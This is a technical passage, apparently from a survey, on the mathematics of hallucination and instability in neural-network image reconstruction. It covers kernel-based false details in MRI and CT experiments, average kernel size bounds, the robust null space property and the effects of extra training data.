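Gottschling and colleagues tested this by adding details to training images. In the MRI experiment, they added drawings of a thumb and Mickey Mouse to a brain image. They designed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the kernel, while the thumb had relatively large measurements. The scan kept 20% of the Fourier coefficients of a 256 by 256 image. The network, a U-Net applied to the crude image A\*y, was trained on the altered image and 1,200 other brain images from fastMRI, for 500 rounds with noise in the measurements and 100 without.

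The team then gave the network measurements of the same brain with only the thumb, and with neither drawing. Neither image was in the training set. The Mickey Mouse appeared in both reconstructions, but the thumb appeared only in the first.

Once the network had learned the training image, its result for the brain with only the thumb was inevitable, because the two images had identical measurements. The brain without either drawing is a better test because removing the thumb clearly changes the measurements. The network responded correctly to that change but still added the Mickey Mouse. However, the planted detail was artificial, because it was complex-valued while the team had stored the ordinary training images as real-valued. A real lesion is also unlikely to lie exactly in the kernel.

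The CT experiment used a detail just outside the kernel. The image again had 256 by 256 pixels, and 50 viewing angles gave 18,350 measurements. The team started with the word "SIAM" on a black background, written here as w, and computed

d = (I − (A\*A + αI)⁻¹A\*A)w, with α = 0.01.

This formula multiplies the part of w along a singular vector with singular value σ by α/(σ² + α). This factor is close to 0 when σ is much larger than 0.1 and close to 1 when σ is much smaller. The result is a version of the text that the scan records only weakly.

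The network, a U-Net applied to filtered back projection, was trained first on 25,000 images of ellipses and then on 95 CT images, one of which contained the text. The training set did not include the clean version of that image, and when the team reconstructed it, the text appeared there too. Because Ad was not zero, a sufficiently sensitive decoder could have told the two images apart, so the experiment illustrates Theorem 4.1 better than the drawing in the kernel does. The team chose d so that ‖Ad‖ was much smaller than ‖Ax‖, whereas the theorem compares L‖Ad‖ with ‖d‖. The result therefore agrees with the theorem but does not test its bound.

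In both experiments, the test image was also extremely close to a training image. The experiments show that a network can memorise an unmeasured detail and reproduce it on the same anatomy, but not how often it would reproduce one patient's lesion in another patient's image.

### Good results on known images

Theorem 4.3 concerns a decoder with Lipschitz constant L whose error is at most δ on a finite set T of signals, which may include both the training and the test images. If d is a detail with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ/(4L), then there are infinitely many model classes M that contain T and on which the decoder hallucinates. More precisely, for any probability distribution on M that assigns T probability at most q, there is a probability of at least 1 − q that the decoder's output for a random signal X lies within 2δ of X + λd, where λ is a complex number of modulus 1.

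The construction is simple. Choose a signal x′ in T and a small vector h, and add to T the signals

x′ + eⁱⁿ(h + d), n = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor eⁱⁿ has modulus 1, so each new signal is x′ with a version of the detail added. Its measurements differ from Ax′ by less than δ/(2L), so the decoder's output differs from Ψ(Ax′) by less than δ/2. The output is within 3δ/2 of x′. Since h has norm at most δ/2, the output is within 2δ of the new signal with the detail removed, so every hallucination in this proof is the omission of a detail.

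The proof rules out a guarantee based only on a small error over T. Because it takes a decoder first and then builds a model class on which that decoder fails, it doesn't show that brain images form such a class, or that every decoder fails on one fixed class. Gottschling and colleagues stress that this failure is not overfitting, because T can include the test set.

A representative test set would still help. If n test images came independently from the distribution on M, the chance that all of them fell in T would be at most qⁿ. Unless q is close to 1, a large test set would almost certainly expose the failure. Rare details are more dangerous because a test set can easily omit them. If signals outside T made up one image in a thousand, a test set of 100 images would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

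The theorem also guarantees an algorithm that avoids hallucinations on M. Given y, the algorithm checks whether y equals the measurements of a signal in T, and if so, it uses Ψ. Otherwise, it compares y with Ax′, calculates the factor eⁱⁿ and returns a network whose constant output is the correct signal. This requires knowledge of how M was built, noiseless data and exact arithmetic. The procedure also gives up stability to avoid false details. Considered as a single decoder, it is very steep, because it separates x′ from signals whose measurements are less than δ/(2L) from Ax′.

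### Optimal maps

If no decoder can recover every signal in a class, the natural goal is the smallest possible worst-case error. Gottschling and colleagues define the optimality constant for noiseless measurements as

c(A, M) = inf over Ψ of sup over x in M of ‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖.

The infimum runs over all decoders, however unstable. An optimal map is a decoder that attains it. Such a map may not exist, but there are always decoders whose worst-case error is as close to c(A, M) as desired. The definition also allows decoders that return a set of images, with the error measured at the image farthest from x.

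The proof of Theorem 4.10 contains an example. Let x₁ be a signal perpendicular to the kernel and z a kernel vector of norm 1/2. The class contains x₁, x₁ + z and perhaps other signals whose measurements are unique within the class. Since Az = 0, x₁ and x₁ + z have the same measurements, so a decoder must return the same output for both. The midpoint x₁ + z/2 is 1/4 away from each. No output has a smaller worst-case error, because any output's distances to the two signals add up to at least 1/2. The optimality constant is therefore 1/4.

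Suppose the training set contains x₁ but not x₁ + z. A decoder that fits x₁ exactly has an error of 1/2 on the missing signal, twice the optimum of 1/4. A decoder that fits x₁ to within δ has an error of at least 1/2 − δ on that signal, which is still more than 1/4 if δ is below 1/4. Fitting x₁ this accurately therefore rules out an optimal map. Part (i) of Theorem 4.10 generalises this example by showing that, for any training set size K ≥ 2, there are classes of K + 1 signals where leaving out one signal is enough to cause the same problem. Part (ii) covers classes that contain both signals, on which no decoder can achieve an error below 1/4.

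For an ill-conditioned A with a trivial kernel, the theorem has to limit the decoder's Lipschitz constant. Let the two signals differ by half a unit singular vector with singular value σ. Their measurements then differ by σ/2, and the output can change by at most Lσ/2. A decoder within δ of both signals therefore needs

δ ≥ (1 − Lσ)/4.

An unrestricted decoder can separate the measurements and has no error. In this case the optimal map exists, but a decoder with Lσ < 1 cannot match it.

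In classification, if each image x has a true label f(x), the training pairs (x, f(x)) lie on the graph of f, the function the classifier is supposed to learn. In the example above, however, the training pairs (Ax₁, x₁) and (Ax₁, x₁ + z) have the same input and different outputs, so they cannot both lie on the graph of any function. The optimal map sends Ax₁ to x₁ + z/2, which is not a training signal. If A has a trivial kernel and is well conditioned, this conflict does not arise, because the pseudoinverse of A is a stable map whose graph contains every training pair.

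Training on both signals can still produce the midpoint. A decoder trained ideally with the squared error returns the probability-weighted average of the two, which is the midpoint if they are equally common. If x₁ occurs nine times as often, the average is x₁ + 0.1z, and its error on the rarer signal is 0.45. Minimizing the squared error optimizes average performance, so the decoder can still reconstruct a rare lesion poorly.

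Regularization does not reliably solve this problem. In the 2020 version of the paper, Gottschling and colleagues report that a suitable weight λ on the regularization term gives an optimal map in many cases. For some problems, however, no value of λ gives an optimal map after one training example is added or replaced.

### Kernel size

The error of 1/4 in the example is half the distance between two signals that fit the same data. This calculation extends to any model class and to noisy measurements. The feasible set of a measurement y consists of all signals x in M such that y = Ax + e for some admissible noise vector e. The worst-case kernel size κ is the supremum of ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of signals x and x′ in the same feasible set.

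If the admissible noise vectors are those with norm below ε, two signals share a feasible set exactly when ‖A(x − x′)‖ < 2ε. The kernel size κ therefore accounts for all differences x − x′ that A maps to within 2ε of zero, not only those in the kernel. Increasing ε cannot decrease κ.

No decoder can have a worst-case error below κ/2. Whatever image it returns for y, the distances from that image to two feasible signals add up to at least the distance between the signals, so at least one of the two errors is half that distance or more. Iagaru and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown this bound to be sharp, so no larger multiple of κ is a valid lower bound for every problem.

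The best possible error can still be larger than κ/2. If three signals with the same data form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the best answer is the centre of the triangle, which is 0.58 from each corner.

A decoder is consistent if it returns only images that fit the data to within the noise level, and realistic if it returns only members of M. If a decoder is both, its output belongs to the feasible set and its error is at most κ. But requiring realism can increase the worst-case error. In the example with x₁ and x₁ + z, the optimal output is the midpoint, which shows the detail at half strength and does not belong to M. A realistic decoder has to return one of the two signals, which doubles the worst-case error to 1/2.

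### Average kernel size

One unusual pair of signals can determine κ. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, instead measure how far apart feasible signals are on average. They wanted to know whether the data allow lower errors, because different networks often reach similar errors on the same benchmark.

Their algorithm takes R measurements y₁, …, y_R. For each yᵣ, it collects signals xᵣ₁, xᵣ₂, … for which the measurement model gives exactly yᵣ with some admissible noise vector. It stops after a chosen number S and pairs each signal with yᵣ in an extended dataset. The average kernel size is

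κₚ = [(1/R) Σᵣ (2/(S(S − 1))) Σ over s < t of ‖xᵣₛ − xᵣₜ‖ᵖ]^(1/p),

where p ≥ 1 matches the error of interest. For p = 2, this is the root mean square distance between two feasible signals. The original definition also allows different numbers of signals per measurement and nonlinear measurement models.

Theorem 3.3 states that every decoder has an average error of at least κₚ/2 on the extended dataset. To see why, compare two signals with the decoder's output Ψ(yᵣ):

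‖xᵣₛ − xᵣₜ‖ᵖ ≤ 2ᵖ⁻¹(‖xᵣₛ − Ψ(yᵣ)‖ᵖ + ‖xᵣₜ − Ψ(yᵣ)‖ᵖ).

Averaging over all pairs and measurements gives κₚᵖ on the left and 2ᵖ times the decoder's average error to the power p on the right. The best decoder also has an error of at most κₚ. These inequalities hold exactly for a finite sample and require no assumption about how the signals were drawn, although the sampling method affects the value of κₚ.

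The bound applies only to the extended dataset, where every measurement has several correct answers. In an ordinary test set with distinct measurements, a decoder that memorised the pairs would have no error. The paper connects the bound to performance on new data by adding assumptions about independent sampling and convergence of the test error. Under those assumptions, the probability that the test error falls noticeably below half the average kernel size tends to zero as the sample sizes grow.

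In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling and colleagues tested the bound on localization microscopy, which locates a single light-emitting particle from a pixelated image. The measurement model is nonlinear, so there is no kernel in the usual sense, but different positions can produce the same noisy image. The team simulated four set-ups, from a bright particle with little background light to a dim one with much more. For each set-up, they took 25 measurements and drew 1,501 feasible signals per measurement by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a probability distribution. The table gives root mean square errors in nanometres on the extended dataset.

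| Estimator | Set-up 1 (best) | Set-up 2 | Set-up 3 | Set-up 4 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.634 | 3.965 | 6.296 | 11.635 |
| Median | 2.634 | 3.965 | 6.294 | 11.632 |
| Most probable value | 3.611 | 5.089 | 9.318 | 16.923 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.719 | 5.812 | 8.153 | 16.675 |
| Half the average kernel size | 1.864 | 2.805 | 4.452 | 8.228 |

No estimator has an error below the bound, and the mean's error is almost exactly √2 times the bound in each column. This is because, for the Euclidean distance and p = 2, the mean is the best possible answer, and its error is κ₂/√2 when S is large. A decoder whose error is 41% above half the kernel size may therefore already be optimal, and an engineer who treats κ₂/2 as an attainable target could spend a long time looking for an improvement that does not exist. The same samples give the actual limit directly, as the spread of each feasible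 set around its mean.

For linear A, Theorem 3.5 gives a bound that is faster to compute because it avoids comparing all pairs. Without noise, the method splits each signal into a kernel part and a perpendicular part, then reverses the sign of the kernel part. The new signal fits the same data, and its distance from the original is twice the norm v of the kernel part. The average of v over the dataset is therefore a lower bound for p = 1. With noise, the split also includes the noise vector.

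The shortcut is valid only if the reversed signals also belong to M. For MRI, this would mean that a brain image remains plausible after every unmeasured Fourier coefficient changes sign. That is a strong assumption, and if it fails, the calculation can overstate the limit on accuracy.

### Which hallucinations are unavoidable

A bound on error does not distinguish a false lesion from a slight blur, so Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination separately. A decoder with one output hallucinates a detail d of size η on a signal x if x + d belongs to M and, for every noise vector in some set V, the output is at most η from x + d and at least η from x. For one of these noise vectors, the output must be exactly x + d. One can restrict the norm to a chosen region of the image so that averaging over all pixels does not hide a small lesion.

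For consistent decoders, such a detail must satisfy ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε. The output x + d and x both fit the measurement Ax + e to within ε, so their measurements differ by at most 2ε. By Theorem 4.1, a weakly measured detail is enough for transfer if the decoder is accurate and stable. By this bound, a consistent decoder can't transfer a strongly measured detail.

Theorem 3.2 shows that, when η is at most ‖d‖/2, a consistent and realistic decoder hallucinates d on x if and only if it is too accurate on x + d. The measurement Ax + e is also a measurement of x + d with noise e − Ad, so an output close to x + d is accurate if the true signal is x + d but a hallucination if it is x. One can therefore check for hallucinations without knowing the true image, by looking for signals that the decoder recovers well and that remain realistic when a weakly measured detail is removed.

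Some hallucinations are unavoidable for a realistic, consistent decoder with one output. The diameter D of the feasible set of y is the greatest distance between two of its members. The decoder returns one member of this set, and some other member is at least D/2 away. If that other member is the true signal, the difference between the two is a false detail. For every size η below D/2, Theorem 3.6 guarantees that the decoder hallucinates on some possible true signal, but it does not give the probability of that signal.

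This argument may not apply to a decoder that returns several images, as a diffusion model can, if the images are spread widely enough over the feasible set. The theorem also does not cover decoders that return an unrealistic compromise, such as the midpoint between two signals. The bound of D/2 on worst-case error still applies to both kinds of decoder.

### What real data can reveal

Iagaru and colleagues estimate D from a dataset by finding the signals that fit y to within the noise level and taking the largest distance between any two of them. Half that distance is a lower bound on the worst-case error of any decoder for that measurement. The estimate approaches D from below as the dataset grows, if the samples are independent and every part of M has a positive chance of being sampled. A finite dataset may not include the most distant feasible signal, so the estimate is not a safe upper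 limit on the size of a hallucination.

The method also needs at least two images that fit the same measurement. In fastMRI, it rarely finds even one for a new measurement, which is unsurprising, since scans of different people usually differ by more than the noise at the measured frequencies. An empty result is inconclusive and doesn't show that D is small. For satellite images, the structure of the measurement operator allowed the team to construct feasible images from a smaller dataset.

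They also tested the theory on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The measurement operator blurred each digit and reduced it to 12 by 12 pixels. They trained the same network with expected noise norms of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training. They then inspected the first 100 test reconstructions by eye. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, the one trained at 0.3 produced some, and the one trained at 0.6 produced more, in line with the increase in kernel size.

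In one example, the decoder turned a 4 into a 9. Over 51 noise vectors, the mean absolute difference between the output and the false 9, in the region where the digits differ, was at most 0.70. The difference from the true 4 was at least 0.90. The example therefore meets the definition for any η between those values. Theorem 3.2 does not cover it, because the detail has size 0.90 and any such η is more than half of that.

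The noiseless kernel size was zero because no two MNIST digits have exactly the same small image. Any finite dataset with distinct measurements has a noiseless kernel size of zero, however large the kernel of A is. The closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so a decoder that recovers all the digits accurately may still be very sensitive to noise of that size. The kernel size is informative only if the assumed noise level is realistic.

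When no second feasible image is available, a user can try to make one. Iagaru and colleagues propose a way to test a suspicious detail when A is linear and known. The user first checks that the reconstruction fits the data and looks realistic. They then cover the detail with a replacement from another image, such as healthy tissue in place of a cyst. The software projects the difference onto the kernel, adds the result to the reconstruction and smooths the border. The edited image fits the data as well as the original, apart from a small effect of the smoothing.

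If the edited image looks realistic without the cyst, the scan does not establish that the cyst exists. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that if the projection ruins the replacement, the decoder cannot have hallucinated the detail, but this holds only for the replacement the user tried. Replacing the cyst with different tissue, or making a change slightly outside the kernel but within the noise, might have produced a convincing image.

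## The kernel condition behind sparse regularization

A decoder has to trade accuracy against stability when its model class contains two clearly different signals with nearly equal measurements. In sparse regularization, a condition on the kernel of A ensures that the model class contains no such pairs.

### Minimising the ℓ1 norm

Most images have many pixels but only a few large coefficients in a suitable transform, such as a wavelet transform, which splits an image into localised patterns at several scales. Let H be the matrix of such a transform, and suppose that it preserves lengths, so that its adjoint H\* is also its inverse. Ideally, a decoder would find the signal with the fewest nonzero coefficients among those that fit the data. This problem is NP-hard, so no one knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Sparse regularization instead minimises the ℓ1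 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values:

minimise ‖Hz‖₁ subject to ‖Az − y‖ ≤ η,

where η is an upper bound on the norm of the noise. This problem is convex, so a solver can find a global minimum. A common variant, the LASSO, drops the constraint and minimises ‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Hz‖₁. Replacing H by the differences between neighbouring pixels gives total variation minimisation.

For example, let A map (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃), and let H be the identity. The kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). The signal (3, 0, 0) has the measurement (3, 0), and the signals that fit this measurement are (3 + t, t, t) for any t. Their ℓ1 norm, |3 + t| + 2|t|, is smallest at t = 0, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the correct signal. Minimising the Euclidean norm instead gives t = −1 and the wrong signal (2, −1, −1), which has no kernel component. ℓ1 minimisation recovers the true signal's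 kernel component, (1, 1, 1), even though the measurement contains no information about it. A decoder can therefore fill in the kernel component correctly if its model class allows only one way to do so.

### The robust null space property

The example works because the kernel vectors are spread evenly over three entries. Moving along the kernel to shrink one entry makes the other two grow. The robust null space property is a general version of this condition. A matrix B has the property of order s if there are constants 0 < ρ < 1 and γ > 0 such that

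‖v_Ω‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)‖v_Ωᶜ‖₁ + γ‖Bv‖₂

for every vector v and every set Ω of at most s positions. Here v_Ω keeps the entries of v in Ω, v_Ωᶜ keeps the others, and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm. For sparse regularization, B is AH\*, which maps coefficients to measurements.

For v in the kernel of B, the last term is zero. Since ‖v_Ω‖₁ ≤ √s‖v_Ω‖₂, the inequality then gives ‖v_Ω‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v_Ωᶜ‖₁. The absolute values of any s entries of a nonzero kernel vector therefore sum to less than those of the remaining entries. Adding a nonzero v to a vector whose nonzero entries all lie in Ω lowers the ℓ1 norm by at most ‖v_Ω‖₁ inside Ω and raises it by ‖v_Ωᶜ‖₁ outside, so the norm increases. Without noise, ℓ1 minimisation thus returns every s-sparse vector (one with at most s nonzero entries) exactly.

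If v itself is s-sparse, Ω can contain all its nonzero entries. The middle term is then zero, and

‖v‖₂ ≤ γ‖Bv‖₂.

A sparse vector of norm 1 has measurements of norm at least 1/γ, so it cannot lie near the kernel unless γ is large. The size of γ therefore matters as much as whether the property holds. The matrix above has the property of order 1 with ρ = 1/2 and γ = 1.12. The earlier matrix that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.01·x₂) also has the property of order 1, but only with γ of at least 100, because the sparse vector (0, 1) has measurements of norm 0.01.

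The pairs that make a decoder unstable need one more step, because the difference of two s-sparse vectors c and c′ can have 2s nonzero entries. Split those positions into two sets of at most s each, and let a and b be the Euclidean norms of v = c − c′ on the two sets. Applying the property to each set gives

a ≤ ρb + γ‖Bv‖₂ and b ≤ ρa + γ‖Bv‖₂.

Adding these inequalities and using ‖v‖₂ ≤ a + b gives

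‖c − c′‖₂ ≤ (2γ/(1 − ρ))‖B(c − c′)‖₂.

With ρ = 1/2 and γ = 1.12, two sparse signals a distance 1 apart have measurements at least 0.22 apart. So no two clearly different sparse signals have almost equal measurements.

The corresponding recovery theorem, which Gottschling and colleagues take from the theory of compressed sensing, also covers noise and signals that are only roughly sparse. If AH\* has the robust null space property of order s and ‖e‖ ≤ η, every solution x̂ of the minimisation problem satisfies

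‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁σₛ(Hx)/√s + C₂η.

The distance to sparsity, σₛ(Hx), is the sum of the absolute values of all but the s largest coefficients. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on ρ and γ. The survey *Flavors of Compressive Sensing* uses "stable" for methods that cope with imperfect sparsity and "robust" for those that cope with measurement error. Gottschling and colleagues use "stable" for methods that cope with measurement error.

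The theorem bounds the error, but this does not by itself bound the local Lipschitz constant. If a sparse signal is measured with two different noise vectors of norm at most η, the reconstructions are at most 2C₂η apart. But if the noise vectors differ by much less than η, the ratio of output change to input change could still be large.

### The same condition for any model class

Sparsity is not essential to this argument. Suppose that a decoder Ψ recovers every signal x in a model class M with error at most C‖e‖, for every noise vector e. Take two signals x and x′ in M and give Ψ the measurement Ax′. This is a noiseless measurement of x′, so the output must be x′. It is also a measurement of x with noise A(x′ − x), so the output must lie within C‖A(x − x′)‖ of x. Therefore

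‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖ for all x and x′ in M.

The converse holds with a factor of 2. Suppose the decoder returns the signal in M whose measurements are closest to y, assuming one exists. Its measurements lie within ‖e‖ of y and so within 2‖e‖ of Ax. By the inequality above, the error is at most 2C‖e‖.

The inequality gives a lower bound on C for each pair of signals in the class. If M contains an image both with and without the tumour-like spot described earlier, C must be at least about 70.

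A suitable random linear map to about ln(K)/ε² dimensions preserves all distances between K given points to within a factor of 1 ± ε, so a training set can satisfy the inequality with C close to 1. But if the points span the space, this does not guarantee precise reconstruction beyond a very small neighbourhood of them. Bourrier, Davies and colleagues (2013) give this warning in *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems*, as part of a general theory of model classes.

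### Instance optimality

Real signals are rarely exact members of a model class. Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009), in *Compressed sensing and best k-term approximation*, asked when a decoder can have an error proportional to the signal's distance from the class of k-sparse vectors. Such a decoder is instance optimal, meaning that

‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ ≤ C·d(x, M) for every signal x,

where d(x, M) is the distance from x to M, possibly in a different norm. As Bourrier and colleagues restate the result, an instance optimal decoder can exist only if every kernel vector h satisfies

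‖h‖ ≤ D·d(h, M − M)

with D = C. Here M − M is the set of differences between members of M, which for k-sparse vectors is the set of 2k-sparse vectors. Conversely, this inequality guarantees a decoder with C = 2D. Bourrier and colleagues proved much the same equivalence for arbitrary model classes.

To prove the first half, write a kernel vector as h = x − x′ + r, with x and x′ in M. Since Ah = 0, the signals x + r and x′ have the same measurements. The decoder recovers x′ exactly because x′ belongs to M, so it also returns x′ when the true signal is x + r, with error ‖h‖. The distance from x + r to M is at most the size of r, so ‖h‖ is at most C times the size of r. Choosing x and x′ to make r as small as possible gives the inequality.

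The decoder in the second half returns the signal closest to M among those that fit the data. Finding that signal may be computationally intractable, so the result concerns what is possible in principle.

The choice of distance also matters. If both sides use the Euclidean norm and M is the set of k-sparse vectors, M − M contains every coordinate axis. For a kernel vector h, the inequality then gives |hᵢ|² ≤ (1 − 1/C²)‖h‖² for each entry hᵢ. Apply this to the projection of the i-th unit vector onto the kernel, whose i-th entry equals its squared length. That squared length is therefore at most 1 − 1/C². The squared lengths of all N projections add up to the dimension of the kernel, which is at least N − m, so

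C ≥ √(N/m).

C must be at least 2 with 25% sampling, which is mild, but at least 10 with 1% sampling. Bourrier and colleagues found the same kind of obstacle for every model whose differences contain an orthonormal basis, including low-rank matrices. The recovery theorem avoids this obstacle by measuring the distance to sparsity in the ℓ1 norm.

With noise, the condition applies to every vector h, not only to those in the kernel:

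‖h‖ ≤ D₁·d(h, M − M) + D₂‖Ah‖.

For h = x − x′ with both signals in M, the first term on the right is zero, which leaves the inequality for pairs. Bourrier and colleagues also showed that if decoders with such guarantees exist for every known noise level, there is one that works without being given the level, up to a change in the constants. This matters in practice because the ℓ1 problem above needs the bound η, but again the theorem does not provide an efficient algorithm.

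### Generative models

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, replaced the sparse vectors with the possible outputs of a generative model G, which turns a short code of k numbers into an image. The difference of two sparse vectors is again sparse, but the difference of two face images does not look like a face. They therefore imposed the condition directly on differences. Their set-restricted eigenvalue condition requires

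‖A(x − x′)‖ ≥ α‖x − x′‖ − β

for all outputs x and x′ of G, with constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. If β = 0, this is the inequality for pairs with C = 1/α. A positive β exempts pairs less than β/α apart, because a general Lipschitz G may behave badly at very small scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets this condition beside the restricted isometry property, which requires A to nearly preserve the length of every 2s-sparse vector.

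To reconstruct an image, the algorithm adjusts the code w by gradient descent to reduce ‖AG(w) − y‖². Suppose that the final misfit is within τ of its minimum. For a random A that satisfies the condition and at most doubles the length of any fixed vector with high probability, the error is then, again with high probability, at most

(4/α + 1)·d(x, M) + (2‖e‖ + τ + β)/α,

where M is now the set of outputs of G. Like the bound for sparse regularization, this has one term for the distance to the class and another for the noise.

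Bora and colleagues proved that, for a network G with d layers and ReLU activation, a matrix A of random Gaussian entries satisfies the condition with high probability once m is of order kd·log N. In experiments on handwritten digits and faces, with codes of 20 and 100 numbers, their method needed as little as a fifth to a tenth of the measurements that the LASSO did for the same accuracy.

These results do not transfer directly to a scanner, because the proof requires a random A and the physics of MRI restricts A to Fourier measurements. Since G learns from images alone, nothing in its training prevents it from producing two different images that give nearly identical measurements in a particular scan. Separately, a lesion that G cannot produce adds to d(x, M), so the error can be large even without noise.

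### Higher accuracy at the cost of stability

Plain sparsity is also too crude for most imaging. A single fine-scale wavelet has one nonzero coefficient, but most of its energy lies at high frequencies. If the scan skips those frequencies, this 1-sparse vector lies near the kernel, and the robust null space property either fails or holds only with a very large γ. In the January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues therefore used sparsity in levels, which allows at most sₖ nonzero coefficients at the kth wavelet scale.

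Theorem 6.3 in that version compares sparse regularization with more accurate decoders. It concerns one-dimensional signals with N = 2ʳ⁻¹ entries, step-shaped Haar wavelets and the Walsh–Hadamard transform. This transform is an analogue of the Fourier transform built from the values 1 and −1, and is common in optical imaging. Here, the wavelets at each scale affect only one band of frequencies. The scan takes random samples from each band, in numbers proportional to sₖ up to logarithmic factors. The decoder minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm and sets η to the distance between y and the nearest noiseless measurements of a signal in the class, which avoids the problem with fixed η.

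With high probability over the choice of samples, this decoder recovers every signal in a class M of such sparse signals exactly. Its local Lipschitz constant at their measurements is at most

2√2 + (1 + r^(1/4))·8√2/(2 − √3).

Since r = 1 + log₂N, the bound grows only like (log N)^(1/4). It is about 131 for N = 65,536 and 146 for N ≈ 4.3 billion.

The second part of the theorem enlarges the class by two signals, 0 and z. The signal z is the sum of a kernel vector of norm 1, at a wavelet scale that the scan does not sample, and a small multiple κ of a normalised signal from M. Its measurements have norm at most 2κ. Sparse regularization returns only the small multiple, so its error is 1. Any decoder with an error of at most 1/p on the whole enlarged class, for some p > 2, has a worst-case error at least p times smaller than that of sparse regularization, but its outputs for 0 and z must be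 at least 1 − 2/p apart. Setting κ = (1 − 2/p)/(2p) makes its local Lipschitz constant at least p for changes of size up to 1/p. For p = 10, κ is 0.04, and a change of at most 0.08 in the data moves the output by at least 0.8. Sparse regularization keeps its original bound, because the measurements of z are also those of a sparse signal.

At N = 65,536, the theorem proves that sparse regularization is more stable than the accurate decoder only when p exceeds 131. For p = 10, it guarantees that the accurate decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10 and that the constant for sparse regularization is below 131, so either method could be the more stable one. The enlarged class also depends on p, and Gottschling and colleagues constructed it for this theorem. The theorem therefore shows that a large gain in accuracy can require instability, but not that a network which beats sparse regularization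 on brain images has become unstable as a result.

### When the condition fails or does not help

The robust null space property is hard to verify for a given matrix because a direct check has to consider every set of s positions. Even for N = 256 and s = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ such sets. Researchers usually avoid this check by proving that a random sampling scheme has the property with high probability, but such a proof doesn't guarantee that the particular pattern installed on a machine has it.

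The theoretical sample sizes are also far from practical ones. In Theorem 6.3, the number of samples in a band is sₖ times an unspecified constant and several logarithms. For N = 65,536, m = 16,384 and 1,000 nonzero coefficients in total, the logarithms alone multiply to about 820,000. Unless the constant is tiny, the formula gives more samples than there are frequencies, so it describes how the requirement grows with the problem but cannot be used to certify a typical scan. The error bounds are similarly loose. The one behind Theorem 6.3 multiplies η by about 128 at this size, whereas Genzel and colleagues found an amplification of about 2.5 in their worst-case search, for total variation on ellipse images.

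If the property fails, sparse regularization has no special protection against hallucination or instability. In the later revision of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues note that most of their theorems on these problems apply to any decoder, including sparse ones. This is consistent with the failures that worst-case searches have found in sparse methods.

Real images are also only roughly sparse, so the first term of the recovery theorem never vanishes. Suppose the n-th largest coefficient of an image is proportional to 1/n. With N = 65,536 and s = 1,000, σₛ(Hx)/√s is about 10% of the image norm, and the theorem's error bound contains C₁ times this amount. Increasing s reduces the term but makes the condition on A harder to satisfy.

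Even when the method is stable, it can omit a real detail. In the small example above, the signals (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) have the same measurement, (0, 1). ℓ1 minimisation returns the second, whose norm is 1 rather than 2, even when the first is the true signal. When Gottschling and colleagues added the tumour-like spot to a brain image, sparse regularization likewise returned the image without the spot. A localised spot normally adds wavelet coefficients, so when it barely changes the data, ℓ1 minimisation favours the image without it.

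## Training on more data, attacks and noise

The stability of sparse regularization depends on a condition on the measurement operator A. The usual remedies for an unstable network change the training data without using A directly. Engineers can add images, vary the sampling pattern, attack the network during training, or add noise to the measurements.

A decoder must be steep if it accurately recovers two clearly different signals whose measurements are nearly equal. New training data cannot change the distance between the signals or between their measurements. To allow a flatter decoder, a remedy has to increase the error on at least one of the two signals.

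### More images

In the January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues point out that a larger training set contains more pairs of images that could force the network to be steep. Jin and colleagues used 475 images in each synthetic experiment, which form 112,575 pairs. Twice as many images would form about 450,000 pairs.

The number of dangerous pairs depends on the data. Scans of different people rarely form such a pair. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, may be riskier. Rotating an image changes its measurements considerably, but pasting in a small, faint lesion may hardly change them.

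Theorem 6.5 in the same version shows that very little extra training data can destabilise a network. It uses the setting of Theorem 6.3, with the Fourier transform in place of the Walsh–Hadamard transform. With high probability over the choice of samples, sparse regularization recovers every signal in a certain finite class exactly, and its Lipschitz constant satisfies the same slowly growing bound as before. Training on K signals from this class can also produce a network that recovers the whole class exactly.

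The theorem then adds two signals to the training set, each within a distance γ of a signal already in it. For every γ between 0 and 1, these two signals can be chosen so that any network that minimises the new training error has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 1/γ, for changes of size up to γ. Sparse regularization does not use the training set, so the new signals do not affect it.

A simpler construction illustrates the mechanism by adding one signal, x + z, to a training set that contains x. The vector z has norm γ and its measurements have norm γ², which is possible because A has a nontrivial kernel. A network that fits both signals changes its output by γ when the data change by γ², a ratio of 1/γ. With γ = 0.01, the ratio is 100, but the image changes by only 0.01. A large Lipschitz constant at such a small scale does not imply a visible artefact, which would require the two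 signals to differ visibly.

Gottschling and colleagues prove that harmful additions exist, but the proof does little to establish how often they would occur among a hospital's new scans. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum with a network large enough to fit every example.

### More sampling patterns

In MRI, one can train a single network on many sampling patterns. For each training image and each pattern, the engineer computes the Fourier coefficients that the pattern would measure, sets the others to zero, and trains the network to reconstruct the image from the result. A real scan supplies data from only one pattern.

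Gottschling and colleagues object that training with random sampling patterns does not change the kernel of the pattern in use. If two images agree at the frequencies that pattern measures, the network receives the same input for both, even if another pattern would easily distinguish them. The extra training may even make the network less stable by improving its accuracy on both images. Their evidence is Deep MRI, a network that its designers trained this way and that Antun and colleagues destabilised with almost invisible perturbations.

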